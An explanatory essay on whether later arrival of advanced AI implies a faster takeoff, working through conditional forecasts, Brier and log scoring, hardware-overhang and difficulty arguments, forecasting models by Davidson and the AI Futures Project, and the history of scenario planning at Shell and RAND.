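# Making conditional claims about AI timelines and takeoff testable and scorable

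## What the claim says and the terms it uses

"Later AI implies faster takeoff" is a claim about two uncertain quantities: the date when AI reaches some advanced level, and the time it then takes to reach a much higher one. Forecasters call the period between the two levels takeoff. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reported on a talk with Carl Shulman in which the two argued that an early "singularity", meaning an explosion of machine intelligence, would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. OpenAI made a version of the claim in a 2023 statement of its plans, reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Many at the company thought the safest combination was AI that comes soon and then takes off slowly, and that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely because less spare computing power would be available.

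Whether this is true matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to pause AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making AI systems safe. He wants to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wants a much bigger slowdown. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Its researcher Eli Lifland has since called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

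But if delay itself makes takeoff faster, a pause gains time before takeoff and loses some during it, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the lost time may be more valuable. The answer also matters to people who only want to prepare, because a government that expects takeoff to last a few months needs to write its emergency rules beforehand, while one that expects ten years can write many of them during takeoff.

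### Timelines, takeoff and forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A forecaster with "long timelines" expects AI to reach the stated level late.

Takeoff is the period between a stated starting level of AI capability and a much higher stated level. A fast takeoff is a short one, whenever it starts. AI could arrive in 2060 and take off in six weeks, or arrive next year and take off over three decades. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect something like the second case, with very short timelines and a very slow takeoff or none at all.

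Cotra gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do almost everything people can) to superintelligence, and calls both terms "very slippery". Estimates of takeoff speed depend on which capability levels mark the start and end. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and gave about a 25% chance that this takes under a year. The chance fell to about 10% when Davidson counted only AI research and development tasks. A claim about "fast takeoff" is therefore neither right nor wrong until it specifies those levels.

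A scenario describes a course of events to explore a possible future, not necessarily to predict it. A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a defined outcome, or spreads probability over a range of dates. The two are easily confused. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They aimed for predictive accuracy but described the story as one of many possible futures. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later.

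A most likely year and a median come apart whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland's personal timeline at the end of 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), shows how long such a tail can be. It put a 10% chance on arrival by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085. No single story could carry all of that. (Lifland's timelines have since become much shorter.)

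A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. To get the probability of a fast takeoff given late AI, one takes the probability that AI is late and takeoff fast, and divides it by the probability that AI is late:

P(fast given late) = P(fast and late) / P(late)

In practice this means discarding every case in which the condition fails and counting the rest. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026 with a model that generates many simulated histories, each with its own guesses about unknown quantities. New evidence from the evaluation group METR suggested to them that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a probability below 4%. They kept only the simulated histories that matched, and in those the median date for an AI that can replace all human AI researchers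 was February 2027. When they also required a match with an estimate for May 2026, the median date moved later again.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition is met, and it is void if the condition is never met. Many forecasts are conditional even though they don't look it. The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so if governments impose a long pause, a missed date will not show that the forecasters were wrong.

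Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide which outcome of a forecast question occurred. They can be hard to write even when the idea behind a milestone is clear. One widely used milestone is the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for AI that can do all of an AI developer's coding work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that an AI qualifies if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Outsiders are unlikely to see a company face that choice, so a forecast question would need a published measurement instead. The obvious candidate is METR's measure of the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that it is unclear what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

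### Two ways to score a forecast

Once the criteria have settled a question, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Two are in common use.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a fast takeoff a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if takeoff is fast and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is slow. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

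The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. The same forecaster scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if takeoff is fast and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it is slow.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 but considers reporting 0.9 to sound bolder. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better. The expected logarithmic score, where higher is better, is −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9.

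The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they treat near-certainty. A forecaster who says 0.99 and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who says 0.999 gets 0.998, which is hardly any worse. On the logarithmic score, the same two mistakes score −4.61 and −6.91. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so giving a probability of zero to something that happens scores minus infinity. This matters for takeoff because some people hold views close to "certainly" or "never".

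Neither score reveals much about a forecaster's skill from a single event. Takeoff will happen at most once, and a forecaster who gave it the wrong odds may still score well by luck.

### Three things "implies" can mean

"Later AI implies faster takeoff" could describe an association across possible worlds. Nobody knows how hard advanced AI is to build or how much hardware it needs, and each possible combination of answers gives a world with its own arrival date and takeoff. On this reading, the claim is that fast takeoff is more common in worlds where AI comes late than in worlds where it comes early. This association is what matters to planners who only wait and watch, and who need to know whether to expect less warning if advanced AI still hasn't arrived by 2040 than they would have had in 2027.

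Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts the opposite association, that takeoff will probably be slower the later AI comes. One reason it gives is that late arrival and slow takeoff can have a common cause. If every small improvement in machine intelligence is difficult and expensive, AI arrives late and then improves slowly.

"Implies" could also be causal, meaning that delaying AI would make takeoff faster than it would have been in the same world without the delay. This is the reading that matters for a pause. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* relies on it when it warns that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the stock of unused computing power.

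A causal claim has to specify which delay it is about, because different measures move AI's arrival date by very different amounts. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lifland's modelling in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would push back the full automation of that research by about two months. A six-week delay to a training run might also affect takeoff differently from a six-week delay to AI.

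The claim could instead be about what happens inside one forecasting model. In the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025, early AI and fast takeoff go together, contrary to the claim. The group looked at how long each successive doubling of AI's contribution to research takes, counting only AI's growing skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling took less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which produces a very rapid takeoff. Among simulations where AI became a superhuman coder in 2027, the figure was 35%.

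The result is a real property of the model, but it is weak evidence about the world. Part of it comes from settings that strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the coding milestone. Another part comes from the modellers' decision to correlate how quickly AI improves at coding with how quickly it improves at research judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, was not sure the result is correct. He was partly drawn to the opposite view, that after a long wait the accumulated computing power would make takeoff extremely fast. Given his doubts, others probably shouldn't treat the result as a finding.

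### An example with easy and hard software

The association and the causal effect can point in opposite directions, and both can be real. A small made-up example shows how.

Suppose that the software for advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to invent, and nobody knows which. If it is easy, AI comes early with probability 0.8 and takeoff is fast with probability 0.6. If it is hard, both probabilities are 0.2. Suppose also, for now, that delay itself has no effect on takeoff, so the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.6 if software is easy and 0.2 if it is hard, whether AI comes early or late.

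The example uses 100 equally likely worlds. The last column shows a second version, in which lateness does have an effect.

| Software | AI arrives | Worlds | Fast takeoffs if delay has no effect | Fast takeoffs if lateness adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Early | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Easy | Late | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Hard | Early | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | Late | 40 | 8 | 12 |

AI comes early in 50 worlds, and 26 of those have a fast takeoff, so P(fast given early) is 0.52. It comes late in the other 50, of which 14 have a fast takeoff, so P(fast given late) is 0.28. Delay itself doesn't affect takeoff speed in these worlds, but a fast takeoff is less likely when AI comes late because lateness is a sign that the software was hard.

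Lateness could add 0.1 to the chance of a fast takeoff for both kinds of software, perhaps because computing power accumulates in the meantime. The late worlds would then contain 19 fast takeoffs, and P(fast given late) would rise to 0.38, which is still below 0.52. So "later AI predicts slower takeoff" and "delay causes faster takeoff" would both be true.

Someone who confused the two could do real damage. Imagine a government in a world where AI is about to arrive early. Its advisers read off the forecast that takeoff is fast with probability 0.52 if AI is early and 0.38 if it is late, and they recommend a pause to bring the risk down. But a pause cannot turn easy software into hard software. Of the 50 early worlds, 40 have easy software and 10 have hard. Push all of them late and the expected number of fast takeoffs is 40 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 31, a probability of 0.62. The pause has raised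 the chance of a fast takeoff by ten points, where the advisers expected it to fall by fourteen. (It might still be worth it for the time it gains beforehand. That is a separate question.)

The numbers are invented, but some real forecasts have a similar structure. In Davidson's framework, the amount of computation needed to train AGI plays the role of easy or hard software, because AGI can arrive sooner if it needs less. Davidson used a median requirement of 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and put the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at about 25%. A median of 10³¹ would have raised that chance to about 40%, and the chance of a takeoff lasting under three years from about 50% to about 70%. These probabilities aren't conditional on an arrival date, so they don't settle whether earlier arrival goes with faster or slower takeoff overall, but they do show a common cause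 that favors both early arrival and fast takeoff.

Sandberg and Shulman also started from hard software but reached the opposite conclusion from Forethought. Sandberg wrote that it looked "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". They argued that the wait itself makes takeoff faster, because hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. In the example, this effect is the 0.1 that lateness adds. It would have to be more than 0.24 to outweigh the evidence lateness gives about the software and make late AI predict a faster takeoff. A person can accept both mechanisms and still not know whether late AI predicts a faster or slower takeoff, since that depends on which effect is larger.

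## Arguments that later AI brings a faster or a slower takeoff

### Hardware that piles up while software lags

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from a popular argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had made in several versions. According to this argument, computers more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, and somebody will write the software for human-level AI within about twenty years after that, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

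The step from cheap hardware to working software is doubtful. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg pointed out that hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depends on rare insights that come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

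From there the argument for a late, fast takeoff runs as follows:

1. Missing ideas about software, not missing hardware, determine when human-level AI arrives.
2. Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for those ideas.
3. If the search takes long, developers will already have far more computing power than they need to run one human-level AI.
4. They can use the surplus at once to run many copies, or faster ones, and these speed up AI research.
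5. So late AI takes off fast.

The surplus in step 3 is an overhang, meaning computing power that already exists when a capability arrives and that developers can immediately use to run or improve it. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, the first human-level AI will need roughly the biggest computer anyone can afford. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, and takeoff can go only about as fast as new hardware arrives.

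An overhang can get large. Davidson uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year wait and 256 times as much after twenty years.

Step 1 fits the AI of 2010 better than the AI of today. Developers can now trade hardware against software to a fair extent, since a bigger training run makes up for less efficient algorithms. If that trade is always available, extra hardware makes AI arrive sooner and never piles up unused. A long wait would then mostly show that AI needs more computing power than people thought, and the accumulated hardware would go into meeting that need. An overhang can build up only if AI lacks something that more hardware can't replace. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considered two abilities especially plausible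 candidates for what current methods lack: learning continuously from experience, and learning from as little data as people do. He wasn't sure that AI needs either ability to speed up AI research.

Step 4 is also in some tension with Sandberg's reason for believing step 1. If ten thousand people can't do in one year what a thousand do in ten, then ten thousand copies of an AI presumably can't either. Faster copies would partly avoid this limit, because an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person can work through a chain of ideas in a hundredth of the time. But Sandberg also blamed the bottleneck on experiments, whose results researchers have to wait for. An overhang speeds up takeoff much less if experiments remain slow.

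Sandberg's remark that a late but smooth change is hard to argue for also depends on step 1. The remark is persuasive if AI is late because researchers lack a necessary idea. But AI could also be late because every stage of the work is hard, including the stages after human level, and in that case a slow takeoff would not be surprising.

Shulman and Sandberg's claim is an association, because it compares worlds where software is the bottleneck with worlds where hardware is. The mechanism is causal, though, because hardware accumulates over time. Sandberg drew causal conclusions from it, and considered slowing hardware growth or speeding up work on emulating human brains in software so that a takeoff would begin before a big overhang built up. The causal claim covers only delays during which hardware keeps growing.

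### The argument against pausing AI

A pause could be a delay of that kind. The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* says that some people worried about AI used to favor advancing it as quickly as possible, so that the smartest AIs would always need nearly all the world's hardware and no single breakthrough could release thousands of very fast copies. The page calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to being able to align such AIs. That is a reason not to race, but it doesn't show that a pause would leave takeoff speed unchanged.

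AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions under which a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later. First, governments must lift the limit suddenly or developers must evade it. Second, progress must then be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. The first condition may not hold, because a government could raise the limit in steps. The second depends on how many chips companies buy while the limit is in force. If a company's computing power kept growing 2.2-fold a year through a three-year limit, it could afterwards train with about eleven times as much compute as before. But a company that isn't allowed to train bigger models has less reason to buy chips, so the increase would probably be smaller.

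*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a toy model that makes the causal argument more precise and also shows how fragile it is. In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has a limited reserve of possible improvement, which the post calls an overhang, using the word more broadly than it is used here. Takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level, so developers who have drawn less on one reserve by then must have drawn more on another. Software is the largest reserve and the quickest to use up once AI does the research. A pause that mainly slows software progress therefore leaves more of the fastest kind of progress for takeoff.

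The same reasoning is also an argument against rushing. When developers in the model draw on the spending reserve three times as fast before takeoff, AI arrives sooner, and the peak speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Most of the rise comes from the assumption that a computer big enough to train a larger model can also run more copies of it once training ends. Without that assumption, the same change raises the peak only from 25.5 to 28. The parameters are partly arbitrary, and the post warns against taking the absolute values seriously.

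One commenter objected that the spending reserve grows as the world produces more AI chips, so spending heavily now would leave it less time to grow. With that correction, early spending might slow takeoff after all. Another commenter pointed out that technical limits set the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. A pause might give governments the control they need to go far slower than the technology allows.

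Whether a delay makes takeoff faster depends on which input it holds back. Limiting algorithm research while chip factories keep running is the worst case, whereas limiting chip production tends to reduce an overhang.

### How much computing power is really spare

Many people doubt that there is much of an overhang, because leading developers already spend close to what they can afford on computing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would exist around 2030. Epoch AI expected it closer to 2035, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

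A company facing longer lead times for hardware can't suddenly multiply its hardware by ten. By Sandberg's reasoning, AI that arrived now would be close to hardware-limited, so takeoff would be slower. The longer lead times also weaken the argument for a fast takeoff later, because hardware would accumulate more slowly.

The objection still leaves some room for an overhang. A developer that spends its whole budget on training has a lot of spare computing power when training ends, because the same machines can run copies of the new model. The largest training run also uses only a share of the world's chips. Davidson's fastest takeoffs, which last under a year, rely heavily on developers increasing that share. But developers have the most room to increase it when AI turns out to be easy and comes early, so this spare capacity favors a fast *early* takeoff.

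Developers can also use an overhang before human-level AI exists. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that if developers can't train AGI by about 2035, the world will have enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AIs of the day. Developers could use that computing power to make those weaker AIs more capable, for instance by letting them reason at length or make many attempts at each problem. Davidson thought this alone could easily bring AGI forward by about five years, which would leave less time for the overhang to grow.

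### Difficulty and the order of automation

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI becomes able to do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower in 2035 than in 2027, and slower still in 2045.

One argument for linking later AI to a slower takeoff is that if progress is hard and costly, AI will both arrive late and improve slowly. Its weak premise is that progress stays hard once AI takes over the research. In Sandberg's picture, the hard part is finding a few missing insights, and the rest is easy once someone has them.

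AI capabilities have risen fairly steadily over the past decade, which fits the view that the difficulty of building advanced AI is spread across many steps. But this trend is a poor guide to takeoff speed in scenarios where advanced AI arrives late, because if it still hasn't arrived by 2045, the trend has probably broken.

Forethought's other argument is based on three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better software, designing better chips and producing more chips. The software loop is the fastest because it doesn't require building anything physical, and chip production is the slowest. The faster loops are likely to be automated earlier, so an intelligence explosion in 2027 would be driven mostly by better software, while a later one would depend more on chip production.

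This doesn't quite show that a later takeoff would be slower. AI that can do all AI research in 2045 can still improve software quickly, and by then it may also have automated chip design and chip factories, which could make takeoff faster. In his personal forecasts from December 2025, Lifland raised the chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years from his model's 43% to 60%, largely because the model left out automated hardware research and production. A late takeoff would be slow only if the software loop turned out to be weak. A long wait might be evidence of that, but this reasoning relies mostly on the argument about difficulty.

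Both of Forethought's arguments support an association across possible worlds, so neither gives any reason to think that pausing AI would slow takeoff.

### Why a smaller gap can go with later AI

In Davidson's model, later AI is associated with a faster takeoff in some ways and a slower one in others. The full report, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The length of takeoff, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute needed to get from 20% to full automation, and the speed is how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess for the distance was four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more effective compute, though anything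 from one to eight tenfold increases seemed plausible.

In a simple version of the model with human investment alone, effective compute roughly triples each year and takeoff lasts eight years. Modeling investment more carefully lengthens takeoff to twelve years. Letting AI do part of the research shortens it to five, and allowing for uncertainty in the inputs gives a median of about three.

If AGI is easy to build, takeoff is more likely to be fast as well as early. The distance from today's AI to AGI is then short, and the gap between 20% and full automation can't be larger than that distance. Developers will also still be using a small share of the world's chips when they start to cross the gap, so they can speed up by using more.

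If the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, the relationship reverses. A smaller gap then makes 20% automation harder to reach, so it comes later. Human researchers work longer without much help from AI, which delays AGI. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays AGI by three years.

A made-up example reproduces this result. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until AI can automate 20% of tasks, and by one order of magnitude a year after that. This 2.5-fold speedup is about what Davidson's simulations attribute to automation.

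| Distance from today's AI to AGI | Gap from 20% to full automation | Years to 20% automation | Length of takeoff | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 factors of ten | 4 factors of ten | 10 | 4 years | 14 |
| 8 factors of ten | 2 factors of ten | 15 | 2 years | 17 |
| 5 factors of ten | 2 factors of ten | 7.5 | 2 years | 9.5 |

Narrowing the gap from four factors to two, with AGI still eight factors away, halves the length of takeoff and delays AGI from year 14 to year 17. If the gap is two factors but AGI is only five factors away, takeoff is just as short and AGI arrives in under ten years.

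The version with equal difficulty supports "later AI, faster takeoff" only as an association, because the small gap makes AI arrive later and takeoff go faster. Delaying AI on purpose would not narrow the gap, so this part of Davidson's model gives no argument against a pause.

The model also allows a late, slow takeoff, which Sandberg found hard to argue for. If AI is hard to develop, developers may by then already be using as large a share of the world's chips as they can, and hardware may be near its physical limits. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would need at least 10³⁸ operations, a hundred times the median guess. Very slow takeoffs in this model nearly always come late.

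### How the AI Futures Model links arrival and takeoff

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In this model, once AI does all the coding, further coding gains matter less and less, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, becomes the main driver of takeoff.

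A reader's summary in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the equations. Two numbers decide whether improvements in taste alone can make progress accelerate. One, here called m, is how many times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. The other, β, measures how much harder software gets to improve as it gets better. If computing power and coding stay fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress therefore speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes b times as long as the one before, where

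b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. These make b about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But m and β are very uncertain, and b is below 1 in 38% of simulated runs. The very rapid takeoffs are the runs with b below about 0.7, the value in the earlier AI 2027 model. They make up 17% of all runs and 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. For b to be that low, m must be more than twice β.

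Shared settings and the modellers' own assumptions explain part of this link between early arrival and fast takeoff, but something else in the model also makes late takeoffs slow. A critic in the same discussion noticed that making longer coding tasks harder to master lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers suspected that the later start was responsible and tested this by delaying the Automated Coder in two different ways. One put it in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044, and the other put each a month earlier, so takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The modeller thought late takeoffs were slower mainly because computing power grows more slowly by then, though a change in how efficiently AI does the coding might also contribute.

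A simpler model built at METR approximates the project's assumptions about computing power after 2030. In this model, computing power doubles in 2030, and its yearly growth falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. At those rates, computing power would grow about 15-fold during a four-year takeoff starting in 2030, but only about eightfold during one starting in 2040. Total computing power would be over 500 times larger in 2040 than in 2030.

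In these runs, that enormous stock doesn't make takeoff faster, although Shulman and Sandberg would expect it to. The settings that delay the Automated Coder raise the effective compute it needs, so the larger stock goes into reaching the milestone and leaves no sudden surplus.

Kokotajlo doubted the correlation because he suspected that, after a long wait, the first methods to work would waste a lot of computing power. Developers would then have a huge stock of hardware and many easy ways to use it better. He also trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thought that how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than particular parameter values. It seems reasonable to treat the correlation as depending on why the modellers think AI is late, which Forethought and Sandberg disagree about.

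Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler model, made a different criticism in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one for whether longer coding tasks get easier or harder to master can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the length of coding tasks is too poorly defined to settle that parameter. This also affects the correlation, because the group of runs with a superhuman coder in 2027 depends on the range the modellers allow for the parameter. A different range could change the 35%.

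Kwa's eight-parameter model gives a median date in 2032 for AI to automate 99% of AI research. Kwa presents it as a model of timelines and not of takeoff, because it leaves out superhuman research taste. It can still illustrate Forethought's point about difficulty if takeoff is defined as the period from 50% to 99% automation. Going from 50% to 99% takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for how readily better AI turns into more automation, and a more than 200 million-fold increase at the slow end. In the model, slower automation therefore both delays the 99% milestone and lengthens the takeoff leading up to it.

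Later updates changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than they clarified the correlation between timelines and takeoff speed. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and small changes made Kokotajlo's takeoff slightly faster. In mid-2026 Lifland and colleagues accounted for the time that companies need to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which favors faster takeoffs. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he put his median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence at about two years, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. He still expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s.

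### Facts that would help decide between the arguments

If advanced AI still hasn't arrived in the mid-2030s, the reason for the delay will be evidence about takeoff speed. Slow but continued progress would support Forethought's view that the work is hard throughout. If capabilities instead stalled for years while hardware kept growing, until one new method lifted them, that would support Shulman and Sandberg's argument. Even then, there would be no immediate hardware overhang if one copy of the AI took up most of a developer's machines, though there might be plenty of room to make it more efficient.

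Growth in computing power is easier to track, through company spending and chip production. If growth falls well below the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI reported for OpenAI, hardware will accumulate more slowly, leaving less new hardware for a late takeoff. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run shows how much further a developer could scale up quickly.

One early piece of evidence about Davidson's gap is Kokotajlo's median estimate, in mid-2026, that AI made software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast. The gap is wide if AI gives researchers a lot of help long before it can replace them. For a given difficulty of AGI, a wide gap points to earlier AI and a slower takeoff.

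The rate at which research taste improves as AI gets more capable may be the most useful quantity to measure. Lifland told AXRP that it is the most important parameter for a fast takeoff and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. In preliminary results since then from a group called P-Zero Research, the model Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, according to Lifland and colleagues. Researchers can repeat such tests on successive models before takeoff begins, which would show whether taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research.

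To evaluate the argument against pausing, one can check whether chip production continues during a restriction, whether developers can still improve their algorithms, and whether the restriction ends all at once.

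## How scenario planning works

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future without predicting it. Planners write a few contrasting stories about how the world around an organization could change, and its leaders test their plans against each one. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made the method famous, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's version was never really about prediction. Pierre Wack, who directed this work at Shell in the 1970s, wanted to change how managers saw the oil business. He thought scenarios that didn't do this had failed, however well made they were.

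### From nuclear war to oil

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the method to American thermonuclear defense projects after the Second World War. Herman Kahn developed it at RAND, a research organization that worked for the US military. Around 1970, Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French subsidiary tried Kahn's approach on their own business.

They chose two uncertainties: whether France would have plenty of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, and whether it would drop the rules that limited Shell's share of the market. Two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios. This two-by-two grid has since become so common that, according to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), most practitioners don't know that more than two dozen other techniques exist.

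A project of this kind usually goes through the following steps, in roughly the order of the Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2021), a training manual:

1. Planners settle on a decision or question and a time horizon.
2. They list the driving forces, meaning the trends and pressures that could affect the answer.
3. They pick the two forces that seem both most important and most uncertain.
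4. They cross these two in a grid.
5. They write a story for each cell.
6. They work out what each story would mean for the organization and what it could do.
7. They choose indicators, also called signposts: nearer events that would suggest which story is coming true.

A lot depends on step 3, but Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde found little guidance in the literature on how to assess the uncertainty of a driving force.

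Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that his first grid, which combined obvious uncertainties, produced only a set of obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. He found it more useful to look for "predetermined elements", the consequences of things that have already happened. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Benares about a week later. In AI, the closest equivalent may be data centers under construction, which largely determine how much computing power companies will have in a year or two, whatever happens to software.

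By 1972 Wack's team had found something predetermined in the oil market. No exporting country had both large reserves and a good use for all the money that pumping them quickly would bring in, so exporters would probably hold oil back. Wack called the scenarios with a supply disruption the most likely ones. Since few managers at Shell believed this, he also wrote scenarios without a disruption, to show how much would have to go right. One of them needed three "miracles": huge oil discoveries everywhere, exporters content to run down their reserves, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of large enough discoveries, but gave only a very small chance to all of them succeeding at once. (With just four independent provinces, it would be below 1%.)

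When the disruption came in the fall of 1973, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centers had been acting on the scenarios, by Wack's estimate. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) blame the small planning team in London for not involving enough top leaders.

The 1973 scenarios treated the disruption as certain but left open when it would come, how far prices would rise and how producers, consumers and companies would react. Wack added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the disruption by 5 or 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. A government could do the same with AI, without needing any probabilities, by asking what it would regret about preparing for takeoff in 2028 if takeoff began in 2033 or 2043.

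### The French school

While Kahn was at RAND, Gaston Berger developed a similar approach in France and named it *la prospective*. According to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*, Berger's scenarios were normative, meaning they described a future for public policy to aim at. A normative scenario about AI might start from a ten-year takeoff and work back to the chip limits and treaties that could produce it.

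French planners later added formal tools, and *Structural Analysis* divides their matrices into three kinds. In structural analysis, experts list the factors in a system and fill in a matrix by rating how strongly each factor influences each of the others, say from 0 to 3. The sum of a factor's row is its total influence, and the sum of its column is its dependence on the rest. Multiplying the matrix by itself reveals indirect influences, such as an export rule that affects when AI arrives by affecting chip supply. Another kind covers the strategies of the actors involved.

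Experts could use structural analysis to discover that AI's arrival date and the length of takeoff share a cause, such as the difficulty of the software. But its ratings aren't probabilities, so they don't give the chance of a fast takeoff if AI is late. The remaining kind of matrix, used for cross-impact analysis, contains probabilities.

### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer invented cross-impact analysis in 1966, and it began as a card game. Kaiser Aluminum gave away thousands of copies of the game for its hundredth anniversary, according to *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994). Each card described a future event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Computer versions run the game many times and count how often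 each event occurs.

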